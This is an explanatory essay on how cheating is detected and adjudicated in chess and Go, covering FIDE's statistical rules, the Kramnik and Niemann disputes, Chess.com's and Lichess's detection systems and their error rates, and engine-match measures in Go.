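An accused player's most promising defense is probably to challenge the calculation, starting with the rating, because FIDE's clause compares the player with others of "comparable Elo rating". Without a correction, an honest player whose rating was as outdated as Velpula Sarayu's would reach a z-score of 5 about once in 160 tournaments rather than once in 3.5 million. Regan does correct for outdated ratings, so the player would have to argue that his correction is too small.

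An accused player's second defense is to challenge the choice of games. The clause covers "a single game, or a series of games or tournaments", and it doesn't require anyone to fix the sample before looking at the results. The player could fairly ask, for example, why the analyst chose these three tournaments and how the other ten came out.

### From complaint to ruling

Anyone with a FIDE identity number can file a complaint, which must be in writing. During a tournament, it goes to the chief fair play officer or, if the event has none, to the chief arbiter. That official warns the complainant about the penalty for a manifestly unfounded complaint, looks into it and sends the complaint and any findings to the Fair Play Commission. The official can dismiss the complaint during the event, but the complainant may file it again afterwards.

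FIDE treats a complaint as manifestly unfounded if it consists only of the "unsupported assumption" that a player is playing too well for their rating. It added the word "unsupported" in 2024, which presumably leaves room for complaints backed by proper analysis.

The Fair Play Commission can appoint an investigatory panel of up to three of its members. The panel considers physical evidence, witness accounts and the statistics, and it can ask grandmasters whether the moves look human. If the panel members all agree that there was no cheating or not enough proof, they dismiss the case. Otherwise they write a report and propose a penalty, but they must first tell the accused player about the case in writing and give them a chance to respond. The full commission then votes on whether to send the report to the Ethics & Disciplinary Commission, which decides on guilt. Cases that rest on the statistical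 presumption follow separate fast-track rules, which is a little worrying because in those cases the player has the burden of proof.

A player who loses the case can appeal to the ethics commission's Appeal Chamber within 21 days, for a fee of 500 euros, and then to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). Investigators and complainants must keep the case confidential until the Fair Play Commission finishes its investigation. National federations handle many cases from lower-level events themselves.

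### When there is a phone

FIDE allows a z-score of 2.50 or more to support other evidence. Such a score is weak evidence by itself, since about three honest players in a 500-player open would reach it. For it to bring the odds of cheating to 100 to 1, the other evidence must already have raised the probability to about 38%, even if every cheat scores that high. If the probability started at 1 in 10,000, that evidence must have multiplied the odds by roughly 6,000. An earpiece or a phone in a player's sock is plausibly that strong, unlike a grandmaster's feeling that a move looked strange.

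Regan asks how often an innocent player would be in the suspicious circumstance and also get a high z-score. He assumes that fewer than 500 honest players a year carry a phone on their body during a game, so one of them would also reach a z-score of 4 less than once in 60 years. Leaving a switched-off phone in a bag under the chair is a more innocent mistake. If 1,000 players a year did that, the coincidence would occur about once in 31 years. Regan does not consider that rare enough and would want a z-score of about 4.27, which reduces the rate to once in 100 years.

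He also describes a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29. If ten players a year dress this way, an innocent one would score that high about once in 200 years. But investigators who watch for ten such oddities would be wrong about once in 20 years, which is the look-elsewhere effect again. More of this player's games later turned up, and the z-score rose above 6.

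Regan also argues that a rare behavior can count as evidence of cheating even if it has no connection with cheating, provided investigators don't keep a long list of such behaviors. Bayes' rule doesn't support this. Green sneakers, his own example of an irrelevant detail, are equally rare among cheats and honest players, so they don't change the odds that a player cheated. A heavy sweater matters because it can hide a device.

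The case of Kirill Shevchenko, a grandmaster ranked 75th in the world, shows how strong a hidden phone can be as evidence. The case began in October 2024 at the Spanish Team Championship in Melilla. TarjeiJS reports in *Kirill Shevchenko Receives 3-Year Ban For Cheating Incident, Admits to Hiding Phone* that he confessed to hiding a phone in the toilet but denied using it to consult an engine. The ethics commission found him guilty and banned him for three years, one of them suspended.

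The Appeal Chamber issued the final decision in 2025. FIDE announced that the ban would run until 18 October 2026, that the suspended part would last another year, and that Shevchenko would lose the grandmaster title. He has therefore been free to play again since October.

A hidden phone and a confession are strong evidence even if the player has made only a few moves, whereas reaching a z-score of 5 normally takes several games of very heavy engine use. FIDE's regulations also treat an attempt to cheat as cheating, so a panel doesn't have to show that any moves came from the engine. Statistics could have added some support in a case like this, but alone they would have been much weaker evidence than the phone.

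### Accusations based on streaks and accuracy scores

From September 2023, Vladimir Kramnik publicized his suspicions by posting statistics about named players on social media. His main target was Titled Tuesday, a weekly Chess.com blitz event with only a few minutes per player. He called it "Cheating Tuesdays", and in May 2024 he published a list of twelve top players under a similar heading. *Case no. 12/2025*, the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission ruling that banned him, describes the dispute in detail.

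FIDE's investigators found that Kramnik relied on winning streaks, accuracy scores and performance ratings. An accuracy score summarizes how close a player's moves were to the engine's best, and a performance rating is the strength that a set of results implies. In one post, Kramnik ironically congratulated a player on a 66-7-5 record over five hours. That is a score of just under 90%, about what a player rated 350 points above the opposition would be expected to achieve. Judging whether it was suspicious would require the opponents' ratings and the number of similar sessions the player had completed.

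Streaks are particularly easy to misread. A player who wins 85% of their games, which is realistic against opponents rated about 300 points lower, has about a 1 in 670 chance of winning the next 40 in a row. But over 10,000 games, which a keen online player can reach in a few years, that player should have about two separate runs of at least 40 wins. With a win rate of 80%, the chance of even one such run is only about one in four, and with 90% there should be about fifteen runs. Picking out the best streak and calculating only its own probability is therefore the look-elsewhere mistake. A proper analysis needs a realistic win probability for every game and has to cover the player's whole record.

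The best-known streaks belong to Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's strongest blitz players. Statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal analyzed them, and the Fair Play Commission later asked Regan, grandmaster and economist David Smerdon, and chess statistician Jeff Sonas to review the question. All four concluded that the streaks were consistent with normal human play. Regan and Sonas endorsed Rosenthal's method after considering Kramnik's objections to it. Smerdon applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found nothing beyond ordinary statistical variation.

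Smerdon's comparison shows what other players of that strength produce, though it would be less reassuring if many of the 50 were cheating themselves. Regan also tested Nakamura's and Daniel Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games with his own model and found no evidence of cheating. His test is based on the moves, so it doesn't share the weaknesses of a streak analysis, although it could miss occasional help. The three experts also objected to using accuracy scores and performance ratings as proof of misconduct. Easy positions raise accuracy scores, just as they raise a raw match rate.

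Kramnik replied that the experts had misunderstood him and that he looks for "overperforming streaks", in which a player does better than expected, rather than winning streaks. Allowing for the opponents' strength would answer one of the objections, but an overperforming streak is still selected from a long record. He also accused Regan of bias and called Smerdon and Rosenthal's work flawed or fabricated. Regan has a stake because he developed the only method that FIDE approves, but Smerdon and Sonas reached the same conclusions about the streaks.

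Kramnik never fully disclosed his method, so nobody outside his team can settle the argument. He disputed the investigatory panel's jurisdiction and refused to answer its questions. The ethics commission therefore left the matter open, although it praised the experts' report.

### The ruling against Kramnik and his appeal

Kramnik said in his defense that he had published accurate statistics and asked for investigations, and that he wasn't responsible for the conclusions readers drew from them. He also said that FIDE and Chess.com had ignored his requests and that he was willing to submit his evidence for independent review. FIDE had already offered him a review. ChessBase's *FIDE statement on the situation involving GM Kramnik and GM Navara* (2025) reported in June 2025 that FIDE was setting up a task force to evaluate his methods and had invited him to present them.

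The majority of the three-member chamber rejected this defense. It held that repeatedly linking named players to suspicious performances, and inviting people to draw conclusions, can amount to an accusation even without the word "cheat". It also held that general concern about online cheating wasn't a sufficient reason to accuse particular people. This makes statistical sense, because if 1 in 50 online players cheats, that rate applies equally to everyone in the event and gives no reason to suspect one of them more than another. The chamber added that Kramnik could have used FIDE's confidential procedure, and that the people who run other detection systems don't publish results about named individuals.

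The chamber's chair, Khaled Arfa, dissented on several charges. He argued that publishing statistics isn't an accusation, and that the experts could not refute a system when they had seen only parts of it. He also thought there were acceptable grounds for suspicion, since other elite players had voiced similar concerns. He cited Fabiano Caruana's public complaint about unchecked cheating in Titled Tuesday, and a video in which Alireza Firouzja suggested that Naroditsky should be banned.

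Arfa is right that an undisclosed method is hard to refute, but that is a poor reason to trust it when people's reputations are at stake. If secrecy protected accusers from criticism, it would be in their interest to explain as little as possible. Fellow players' suspicions are also weak support for an accusation unless they are based on separate evidence, because players read the same posts and repeat the same rumors.

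The accusations did serious harm. FIDE's management board reported that the grandmaster David Navara had suffered panic attacks and suicidal thoughts, and that his rapid rating had fallen by 68 points. Friends of Naroditsky, who died in October 2025 at 29, described him as obsessed with proving his innocence. The Fair Play Commission did not claim that the accusations caused his death, and Kramnik denies any connection.

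FIDE's case had flaws too. The management board had supplied much of its evidence as web links, which can break or change, and the chamber set aside material it couldn't consider reliable. It acquitted Kramnik of three charges, including harming the reputation of others. All three members, Arfa included, found him guilty of cyberbullying and of failing to act as a role model. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a fine of 25,000 euros. The chamber halved the ban, rejected the fine and added twelve months of unpaid work for the chess community.

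World Chess reported that Kramnik said FIDE was punishing him for "raising legitimate concerns". He appealed within a week, alleging repeated procedural violations (Aleshin, 2026, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*). He has also taken the case to CAS, and he told the press in September that he was suing FIDE in a Lausanne court for about $675,000 in damages. *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE* (RIA Novosti, 2026) reported that CAS had scheduled a hearing for 4 December 2026. CAS had not announced a decision by 5 December.

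## Telemetry and case review on online platforms

Chess websites judge far more players than FIDE does. Chess.com, the largest, closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, almost 5,000 a day, according to its monthly update *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026). It closed 163,856 in May (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026). Platforms can work at this scale because they host the games, so they have a digital record of every move and of how the player behaved while choosing it.

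### What a platform can record

Arbiters watch the players in a tournament hall, but most games there leave only a list of moves. An online platform can also collect the signals in this table, each of which has innocent explanations.

| Signal | How cheating could produce it | Innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Window switches | The player opens an engine in another window | Messages, music or a video |
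| Browser extensions | An extension reads the board and marks the best move | Ad blockers and color themes also alter web pages |
| Running programs | An engine runs during the game | The player forgot to close it after studying |
| Camera | The player keeps glancing at a hidden phone | People look away to think |
| Sound | Somebody suggests a move | A television or a family conversation |
| Shared connection or device | A banned cheat opens a new account | Siblings or classmates use the same network |

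An ordinary website can't detect most of this. The browser can report that the player has switched to another window, but not what the player looked at there, so the site can't distinguish a visit to YouTube from a visit to an engine. *Time* reported in 2022 that Chess.com uses these switches as a possible sign of engine use. In a Lichess forum thread, *Cheat detection source code*, a player wrote that a banned teammate, who may have been lying, could think of no reason for the ban except having switched to YouTube during games.

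Window switches are more informative when an analyst compares them with the player's moves. Suppose a player leaves the window before 10 of 40 moves, matches the engine on all 10, and matches it on only 15 of the other 30. If each of the 10 moves had a 50% chance of matching, all 10 would match by luck about once in 1,000 times. The analyst would still have to check that the 10 positions weren't unusually easy. This comparison can't detect a player who uses an engine on a phone, because that player doesn't need to switch windows.

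Chess.com bans engines, plugins and browser extensions in its *Fair Play Policy* (2024) and says it can detect them, but gives no figures for how often it succeeds. An extension that draws on the board has to change the page, and the site's code may detect that change, but an engine on a separate device does not change the page.

### Whether thinking time follows difficulty

Every online game includes a record of both clocks. Some games add a few seconds, called the increment, to a player's clock after each move. The time spent on a move is the clock reading before it, minus the reading after it, plus any increment. A player who has 100 seconds before a move and 91 after it, in a game with a 2-second increment, has spent 100 − 91 + 2 = 11 seconds.

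Eleven seconds is a long time to spend on a move in a three-minute game, but not in one that lasts hours. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026), a study of how people fare in positions that engines consider equal, therefore compares the time spent on each move with the average for the same time control and move number. It first adds one second and takes the logarithm, so that a few very long times don't dominate. If the average logarithm for that time control and move number is 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.7, then 11 seconds is (ln 12 − 1.6) / 0.7 = 1.3 standard deviations above average. In one check, the study also subtracts each player's own average, so that habitually slow players don't count as slow on every move. Someone looking for cheats could use both adjustments.

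People think longer about some moves than others. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) compared the thinking time of players rated 2000 or higher in Lichess blitz games with the gap between the engine's values for the best moves. Average thinking time had a broad peak at a gap of about 10 centipawns, where the choice is close but still matters a little. When one move was clearly better, players found it faster.

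An engine on a phone gives a usable answer to a hard position about as quickly as to an easy one. Most of the time a player spends copying it goes to entering the opponent's move and reading the reply. Suppose a player faces six positions in order of difficulty, from a forced recapture to a very difficult choice. A player thinking for themselves might take 1, 2, 5, 6, 12 and 22 seconds, and someone copying an engine might take 7, 9, 8, 7, 8 and 9. Both average 8 seconds, but only the first player slows down as the positions get harder.

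To test for this, an analyst needs a measure of difficulty, and the obvious ones come from engines. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) uses the number of positions an engine must examine to reach a depth of 24, and also tries the number of legal moves. Neither matches exactly how hard a position is for a person. For example, a grandmaster can play a familiar endgame from memory even if an engine has to search it at length.

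Expertise weakens the relationship further. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) interprets its results on the assumption that experts recognize the best continuation very quickly and sense which positions need more thought. If that is right, a fast, excellent move is normal for a strong player. Honest players also play memorized openings quickly, and may think for a minute about a plan and then play four of its moves in quick succession. A slow connection can add a similar delay to every move and make an honest player's times look uniform.

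The influence of the clock is better documented. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compares two versions of a model that imitates human play, one given the clock times and one not. In positions where the human was critically short of time, the version without the clock played better than the human level by 14.9 centipawns a move, while the version with the clock was within 1.4 centipawns of it. So people play measurably worse in a time scramble, and a player whose accuracy doesn't drop with five seconds left is unusual. The version without the clock also overestimates how long people think in scrambles, and the paper points out that a bot pacing itself this way would give itself away.

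But a cheat's program could also use the better version's predictions of thinking time to decide how long to wait before each move. Those predictions are off by 2.3 seconds on average, too inaccurate to judge a single move but perhaps accurate enough to disguise cheating. Even without such a program, a cheat can wait longer when the position looks hard. A player who consults an engine only at critical moments may produce a natural pattern without trying, because honest players also stop to think at those moments.

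Move time is therefore most useful against careless cheats who copy every move at a steady pace. This research describes ordinary players and bots, and none of it measures how many real cheats a timing test would catch or how many honest players it would flag. An employer who logs how long people spend checking each AI output would likewise need to measure how many careless checkers the log catches and how many careful ones it wrongly flags.

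### How Chess.com closes accounts

Chess.com describes its system in *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. In early 2025, the system was analyzing about 20 million games a day, using more than 100 "gameplay factors". Chess.com doesn't list these factors, but they include strength of play and behavior. When a combination of factors makes a performance extremely improbable, the system closes the account automatically. About 85% of closures happened this way, without human review.

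The share of automatic closures has grown. In an older help page, *Fair Play And Cheat-Detection*, Chess.com said that specialists reviewed every report before the site closed an account. By November 2025, 90% of closures were automatic, according to Kassa Korley, Chess.com's senior adviser on fair play, in *Titled Review Process Explained*. If that still held in June 2026, people reviewed about 15,000 of the month's closures. The fair-play team has a little over 30 members, and not all of them review cases, so an average case can't get much time.

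Many closures are probably easy decisions, such as when a beginner's account plays like Stockfish from its first day. TarjeiJS reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* (2025) that nearly 40% of closed accounts were at most two weeks old, and that the median closed account had played 52 games. Chess.com's system produces regular "checkpoint" reports on new accounts and sometimes closes one after fewer than ten games. Complaints from opponents almost always start an automatic check of the reported player's games, according to Chess.com's *Fair Play Update* (2026).

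Players with a master title get a more careful review, because they can play extremely well without help. The Titled Review Committee has eight analysts, who are titled players, statisticians or both. If one of them thinks a case is strong, analysts study the file and vote for "Conclusive Cheating", "Inconclusive" or "No Concern". Every week the committee discusses each of the three or four most prominent cases for 30 to 60 minutes, with some analysts assigned to argue for closure and others against it.

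Chess.com closes a titled account only if the vote for conclusive cheating is unanimous. This protects honest players but misses many cheats. If eight analysts voted independently and each recognized a real cheat 90% of the time, they would vote unanimously against only 43% of real cheats. In practice the analysts look at the same reports and discuss them, so they will agree more often than that but also tend to make the same mistakes.

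Chess.com's data on Titled Tuesday show that an outstanding result does little to establish whether a player cheated. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* covers one year, in which 674 players exceeded a statistical model's predictions at least once. Chess.com later closed the accounts of 3.6% of them (about 24 players) for cheating in the event, compared with 0.7% of the 3,666 others (about 26). Overperformers were five times as likely to lose their accounts, but 96% kept them, and about half of the closures involved players who had never overperformed.

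### Watching players with Proctor

For prize events, Chess.com also uses Proctor, an app in which players open the website. Korley writes in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* that staff can watch players through front and back cameras, listen to them, and see their desktop and every running application. Staff can also ask a player to carry the camera around the room. Chess.com made Proctor mandatory for prize events in September 2025, though its event rules exempt a few, such as Bullet Brawl.

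Before Proctor, Chess.com used Zoom calls, which couldn't accommodate hundreds of players with two cameras each. Staff called in players who were doing unusually well, at first during breaks in the event. This could disturb an honest player who was having the best tournament of their life. With Proctor, everybody plays under the same conditions.

Between September and December 2025, Chess.com closed six accounts for violations it saw through Proctor. Typically, someone was playing on another person's account or getting advice from somebody nearby. Staff had video evidence in all six cases and didn't need statistics. Korley also reports that closures in prize events fell by half, and that Chess.com had seen only one case of engine use on Proctor since June, which was before the full rollout.

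A fall in closures could also mean that cheaters had learned to hide from the cameras. Korley partly addresses this by saying that the suspicious results that used to require long investigations have nearly vanished too. A hidden engine should still improve a player's results, so this is better evidence than the closures alone. But the company is assessing its own product after about three and a half months, and Korley gives no numbers for those results. Streamers may still wear headphones in Titled Tuesday, which seems lenient. Players have complained about lag and about trouble with VPNs, which route their internet traffic through another server.

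### What the appeal figures leave open

From January through March 2025, Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of those appeals, or roughly 56. That is about one successful appeal for every 5,600 closures. The company mentions the 0.2% figure when it discusses false positives, but it is the share of appeals granted rather than a false-positive rate.

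The published numbers don't show how many closures were wrong. Chess.com would have granted 56 appeals if it had made only 56 mistakes and corrected them all. It would also have granted 56 if 1% of the closures had been wrong, half of those 3,140 innocent people had appealed, and reviewers had recognized about 3.6% of their appeals as justified. Someone with a free account can open another one instead of appealing, and those who do appeal have to persuade the team that runs the system. Where the evidence is statistical, an honest player with a very unlikely run of results may look just as guilty on review.

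Chess.com openly accepts some false positives. It says the rate is "intentional", because an extremely strict threshold would let tens of thousands of cheats continue, and that the number is very small. But errors that affect a very small share of users can still make up a noticeable share of closures. TarjeiJS reported that Chess.com closes 0.3% of its monthly active users for fair-play violations, or 30 in 10,000. If one of those 30 were an honest user, then at 105,000 closures a month, 3,500 people would be wrongly closed each month.

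Confessions aren't conclusive evidence of cheating either. Chess.com has received hundreds, and some are convincingly detailed. One grandmaster, for example, admitted using an engine from about move 17 to the end of a game. But the *Fair Play Policy* requires players who want a second-chance account to acknowledge the violation in writing, which gives innocent players who want to return a reason to confess.

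The company's main argument for secrecy is that "players who cheat are reading this as well". This is a good reason to hide the factors and thresholds, because a cheat who knew that the system looked for steady move times would vary them, and one who knew the accuracy cut-off would stay below it. The argument is much weaker for error rates, since knowing that one closure in 200 is wrong wouldn't help anyone avoid detection.

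Chess.com has let some outsiders examine its cheat-detection system. Natesh Pillai, a Harvard statistician, vetted the algorithms in 2016 and confirmed that they worked as intended, and the US Chess Federation endorsed the system in 2020. Several grandmasters praised it after signing non-disclosure agreements. In *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, Regan used his own methods to reproduce the company's findings on the results of lower-rated players. His check concerns how common cheating is, and none of these reviews produced a published estimate of how many honest people lose their accounts.

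Measuring a detector's false-positive rate would require running it on players known to be honest. A thesis project described in *The intricacies of detecting chess cheaters* produced 56 games, or 112 individual performances, in which it was known who had cheated. Players' pay depended partly on avoiding detection when they were the cheat and on spotting cheats. A platform would need far more games, because even if a detector flagged none of 112 honest performances, its false-positive rate could still be almost 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the detector would have to flag none of about 30,000 honest players. An independent auditor could supply the games and publish only the error rates, so Chess.com wouldn't have to reveal any of the factors its detector uses.

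### Lichess's published detectors

Lichess, a free nonprofit website, publishes the code of its two main detectors. The project page *irwin* describes a neural network that learns patterns of cheating, marks cheats and helps moderators assess suspects. The program fetches a player's games, uses Stockfish to find the best lines in each position, and passes the results to the network, which estimates the probability of cheating. The second detector, *Kaladin*, uses "insights", the statistics Lichess compiles about a player's games. A user in the forum thread *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?* wrote that Irwin looks for play typical of engines and Kaladin for play untypical of the players.

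Anyone can inspect the design, but the code isn't enough to reproduce a ban. Someone who installs Irwin without a database of analyzed players has to analyze a few hundred players to train it, and the resulting network may not give the same scores as the one Lichess runs. Lichess also deleted Kaladin's early code history before publication to keep users' data private.

One user nevertheless tried to audit the system by building a copy and comparing its output with Lichess's bans in August 2022. The user reported a 99.1% overlap in the forum thread *Analysis of Lichess' cheating detection with Machine Learning (ML)* and argued that 1–2% of bans were probably false positives, because those players' scores were barely high enough and their games didn't look especially suspicious.

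A Lichess moderator strongly disagreed, saying that moderators mainly use the models to inform decisions based on several kinds of evidence. The moderator added that Lichess takes steps to keep the models from learning from their own mistakes. Other users pointed out that moderators also see telemetry and links to previously banned accounts, and that Lichess applies the same public mark to people who lose on purpose or share accounts. It would therefore be odd for a copy trained on public games to reproduce those bans almost perfectly.

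The critics of the 1–2% estimate have the better argument. A borderline score shows that the model's result was inconclusive, but a moderator may have had other, clearer evidence. Lichess didn't offer its own estimate, though, and no outsider could calculate one without the private data. Publishing the code at least let people argue about the specifics of how Lichess's system works, which Chess.com's users can't do with its system.

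### The Niemann dispute

In September 2022, Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St. Louis. Carlsen insinuated the next day that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating online when he was 12 and 16 but said he had not done so since and had never cheated in person. The organizers tightened security and found nothing on him.

Chess.com's chief chess officer, Danny Rensch, recalls in Quillette's *The Chess Cheating Epidemic* that the company had already caught Niemann cheating when he was a minor, that Niemann had confessed, and that the company had kept the case confidential. On the day of the game, Carlsen's father messaged Rensch for advice and, when Rensch phoned back, asked how the detection system worked and what Chess.com knew about Niemann. Chess.com had just completed a six-month process to acquire Carlsen's company,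 Play Magnus Group, so it had a business interest in one side of the dispute.

On 4 October Chess.com published a report alleging that Niemann had cheated in more than 100 online games, far more than his own account suggested. Chess.com could use data on window switches and move times as well as the moves, and its report cited Regan in support of some of its conclusions. Regan had separately tested Niemann's recent over-the-board games for the St. Louis organizers and found that Niemann had played more aggressively than his rivals but within the normal range for his rating.

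Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and another player for $100 million and cited Regan's analysis. Regan told Time that the lawsuit stretched his statements too far, because he largely endorsed the Chess.com report. His two positions are consistent because they concern different games, and someone who used an engine at home as a teenager may never have used one in a tournament. Past cheating makes later cheating more likely, but nobody knows by how much. Regan's normal result also doesn't rule out help on a move or two.

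A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in June 2023 without deciding whether Niemann had cheated, and the parties announced a settlement that August. Chess.com let Niemann return to the site and stood by its report. Carlsen acknowledged that there was no determinative evidence that Niemann had cheated in their game. The settlement meant that Chess.com never had to defend its methods at trial.

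## Why Go needs different measures

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The size of the win doesn't matter. An analyst can count how often a player's moves match an engine's, as in chess, but the count is much harder to interpret. In 2018 a European league found a player guilty based on such a count, and its appeals commission reversed the decision two months later.

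### Near-equal moves and forced sequences

A Go position often contains several moves of almost the same value, so a player can miss the engine's first choice without making a mistake. In *On handling online cheating with AI* (2020), a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, the Go player Bill Spight collected 12 positions in which a human's move was nearly as good as the engine's. The engine, ELF OpenGo, estimates the probability of winning after each move. In one position it ran 23,000 simulations of its own choice and only two of the human's move, yet it rated the human's move 1.2 percentage points lower. In another, it rated the human's move 0.1 percentage points higher.

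Other stretches of a game are almost forced, which makes matches easy. When an opponent threatens to capture a group of stones, players save it if they can. In *Decision*, a 2018 thread on the same forum, John Fairbairn found that 64 of 100 consecutive moves in one game were next to the previous stone or one space away from it. He also recalled an event where amateurs tried to guess every move of a professional game they had never seen. As far as he could remember, scores of 60–70% were common.

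Players also learn openings from engines. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) analysed 98,043 professional games from between 1950 and 2021 using the free engine KataGo. After DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, professionals' agreement with KataGo rose sharply in the first 50 moves and much less after that. The normal match rate therefore depends on the year and on which part of the game the analyst counts. A baseline from 2015 would make many honest players today look suspicious in the opening.

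### The 2018 European championship case

The Pandanet Go European Team Championship is an online league for national teams. In the 2017–18 season, Carlo Metta of Italy played Reem Ben David of Israel, and the Israeli team protested. Both players were 4-dan amateurs on a scale that runs from 1 to about 7, so they were strong but not among the strongest amateurs.

The league announced its ruling in March 2018, in Pandanet's *Decision* (2018). It found that Metta had used an engine called Leela. The league forfeited all his games in the top division that season and banned him from that season and the next.

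The league manager, Jonas Egeberg, explained his method in a statement quoted by users of the *Decision* thread. He examined moves 50 to 150, which included 50 of Metta's. He counted a move as similar if it was one of Leela's top three choices and its winning probability was within 5 percentage points of the best move's. In several of Metta's recent in-person games, 70–80% of the moves were similar. In the game against Israel, 49 of the 50 were (98%). The remaining move was Leela's fourth choice and almost as good as its first.

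If each move had an independent 80% chance of being similar, a player would make at least 49 similar moves out of 50 about once in 5,200 games. One forum user got much the same result from a simulation. But users soon asked why Egeberg had picked moves 50 to 150, whether he had chosen that range in advance, and what the same test would find in Metta's other league games.

Spight objected to treating the moves as independent, which he considered a bigger problem in Go than in chess because long forced sequences are more common in Go. He went through the game, reduced the 50 moves to about 12 separate decisions, and assumed that 11 of them matched. If each decision had an 80% chance of matching, a player would match at least 11 of the 12 more than a quarter of the time.

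That figure is too favorable to Metta, because the 80% comes from a count that included obvious moves. The rate for real decisions is presumably lower. At 60%, the chance of 11 or more falls to about 1 in 50, which is still about a hundred times the chance in the first calculation. Spight thought the game was unusual enough to justify monitoring Metta's future play, but not punishing him.

The appeals commission reversed the ruling on 18 May 2018. Pandanet's *Decision on the Italian Appeal* accepted that Egeberg had acted in good faith and that Metta's exceptional performance had understandably raised suspicion. But it held that the Italian team had exposed weaknesses in the analysis, and that nobody had proven a violation beyond reasonable doubt. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is a stricter standard than the "comfortable satisfaction" FIDE requires in chess. The commission advised the European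 Go Federation to have players recorded on camera.

### Professionals who matched less than amateurs

Andrew Simons, a British 4-dan who posts as Uberdude, later collected the same statistic for other games, including some of his own. This table groups the figures he published in *On handling online cheating with AI*. Each performance covers about 50 moves.

| Performances | In Leela's top three | Leela's first choice |
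|---|---|---|
| Metta, disputed game | 98% | 72% |
| Metta, two other league games | 86% and 78% | 62% and 60% |
| 16 by other amateurs | 73% on average (54–88%) | 48% on average |
| 5 by professionals | 67% on average (56–76%) | 50% on average |

The professionals included Lee Sedol, who scored 64%, and Park Junghwan, another of the world's best players, who scored 74%. Both were far stronger than Simons, who scored 80% and 84%.

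Simons suspected that the engine caused this. He put that version of Leela at about 5 or 6 dan amateur, and it had learned from human games, so its top three moves would tend to include whatever a strong amateur finds natural. A professional sees at a glance that some of those moves don't work and plays something else.

With only five professional performances, the six-point gap could easily be chance. But even a true gap of zero would undermine the measure. In chess, the expected match rate rises steadily with rating, so Regan can treat an unusually high rate as a sign of unusually strong play. If much stronger Go players don't match Leela more often, a high rate shows only that someone plays like Leela. They might be copying it, have trained with it, or be about as strong as it is.

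Metta's 98% is still well above the next-highest rate, 88%. If 88% were his normal rate, he would reach 49 out of 50 about once in 76 games, again treating the moves as independent. Across a league, a few honest players would do that every season. His rate for Leela's first choice is less striking, because one of his opponents reached 68% in another game, only two moves fewer out of 50.

### Measuring points instead of matches

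Newer engines such as KataGo estimate the final margin in points as well as the probability of winning. Points measure mistakes better, because the probability hardly changes once a player is far ahead. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a head start of two stones in each game. 华侨网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported that he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with a 99% chance of winning, and won by 11.5. He lost about 7 points of his lead, but his probability of winning would hardly have changed.

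In 2020 the mathematician Attila Egri-Nagy and the Finnish professional player Antti Törmänen proposed using these score estimates to help detect cheating. Their basic measure is the effect of a move, which is the change it makes to the expected margin. If KataGo's estimate is a Black win by 4 points before Black's move and by 2.5 points after it, the move lost Black 1.5 points. Averaging these losses over a game gives the Go equivalent of average centipawn loss.

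A player can keep a low average loss more easily when every reasonable move is about equally good, so it helps to compare the player's choice with the other candidates in the position. Suppose the engine considers five moves, which lose 0, 0.2, 0.5, 3 and 11.3 points. The average candidate loses 3 points and the median candidate loses 0.5. A player who picks the second-best move does 2.8 points better than the average but only 0.3 better than the median. The median is useful here because one terrible candidate can raise the average loss enough to make any sensible move look brilliant.

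Neither comparison measures how hard a good move was to find. If ignoring a threat loses 30 points, answering it earns a lot of credit, even though every club player would answer it. Simons suggested concentrating on moves that the very strong engine Leela Zero chooses and the older Leela does not. A strong amateur is more likely to miss those moves.

The third measure is how accuracy changes once the game is decided. Törmänen, who blogs as antti, wrote in comments on *How to catch cheaters online* (2020) that smart cheats consult the engine while the game is close, then deliberately play worse once they have a safe lead. A player might lose 0.3 points per move up to move 120 and 1.5 afterwards. Honest players do something similar. Because the margin of victory doesn't matter, a player who is 20 points ahead can sensibly give up a few to avoid a complicated fight. The pattern is informative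 only if it is much stronger than in other games the same player led.

In the games that Gao analyzed, higher-rated professionals lost fewer points per move, which is good evidence that lost points reflect playing strength. Professionals as a group also began losing fewer points after AlphaGo appeared, so this measure needs an up-to-date baseline too.

An analyst who knows that a 4-dan player lost 0.4 points per move still needs to know how often honest 4-dan players do that well in similar positions. Regan's model estimates this for chess, but these Go measures don't provide it. They also can't distinguish a cheat from someone whose official rank is too low. A weak opponent can also lower a player's average loss by never posing difficult problems.

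### Judging a single game by eye

Törmänen's own cases show how far an expert can get without such a model. On the Online-Go Server, a stranger whose username meant "god of go" asked him for a lesson. Törmänen looked at the stranger's other games and found one in progress in which the stranger was badly beating a strong Japanese professional. KataGo's first choice matched 46 of the stranger's 50 moves in that game, and two of the four misses were the stranger's first two moves. Törmänen reported the account. Much of his confidence came from the circumstances, since he had put the probability of cheating at 99.99% before he turned on the engine.

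He also wrote about a suspect whose games came with no such context. A reader called yakago ran the same analysis on a game of his own that he said he had played honestly. In that game, Törmänen counted 31 matches with KataGo's first choice in 46 moves, the same number as in the suspect's game. Yakago had counted 26 because his engine ran with different settings. All 31 matches were obvious or common moves, and yakago made more clear mistakes than the suspect, but Törmänen admitted the data hardly separated the two games. He said he would have struggled to convict the suspect on one game, and that three more suspicious games had persuaded him.

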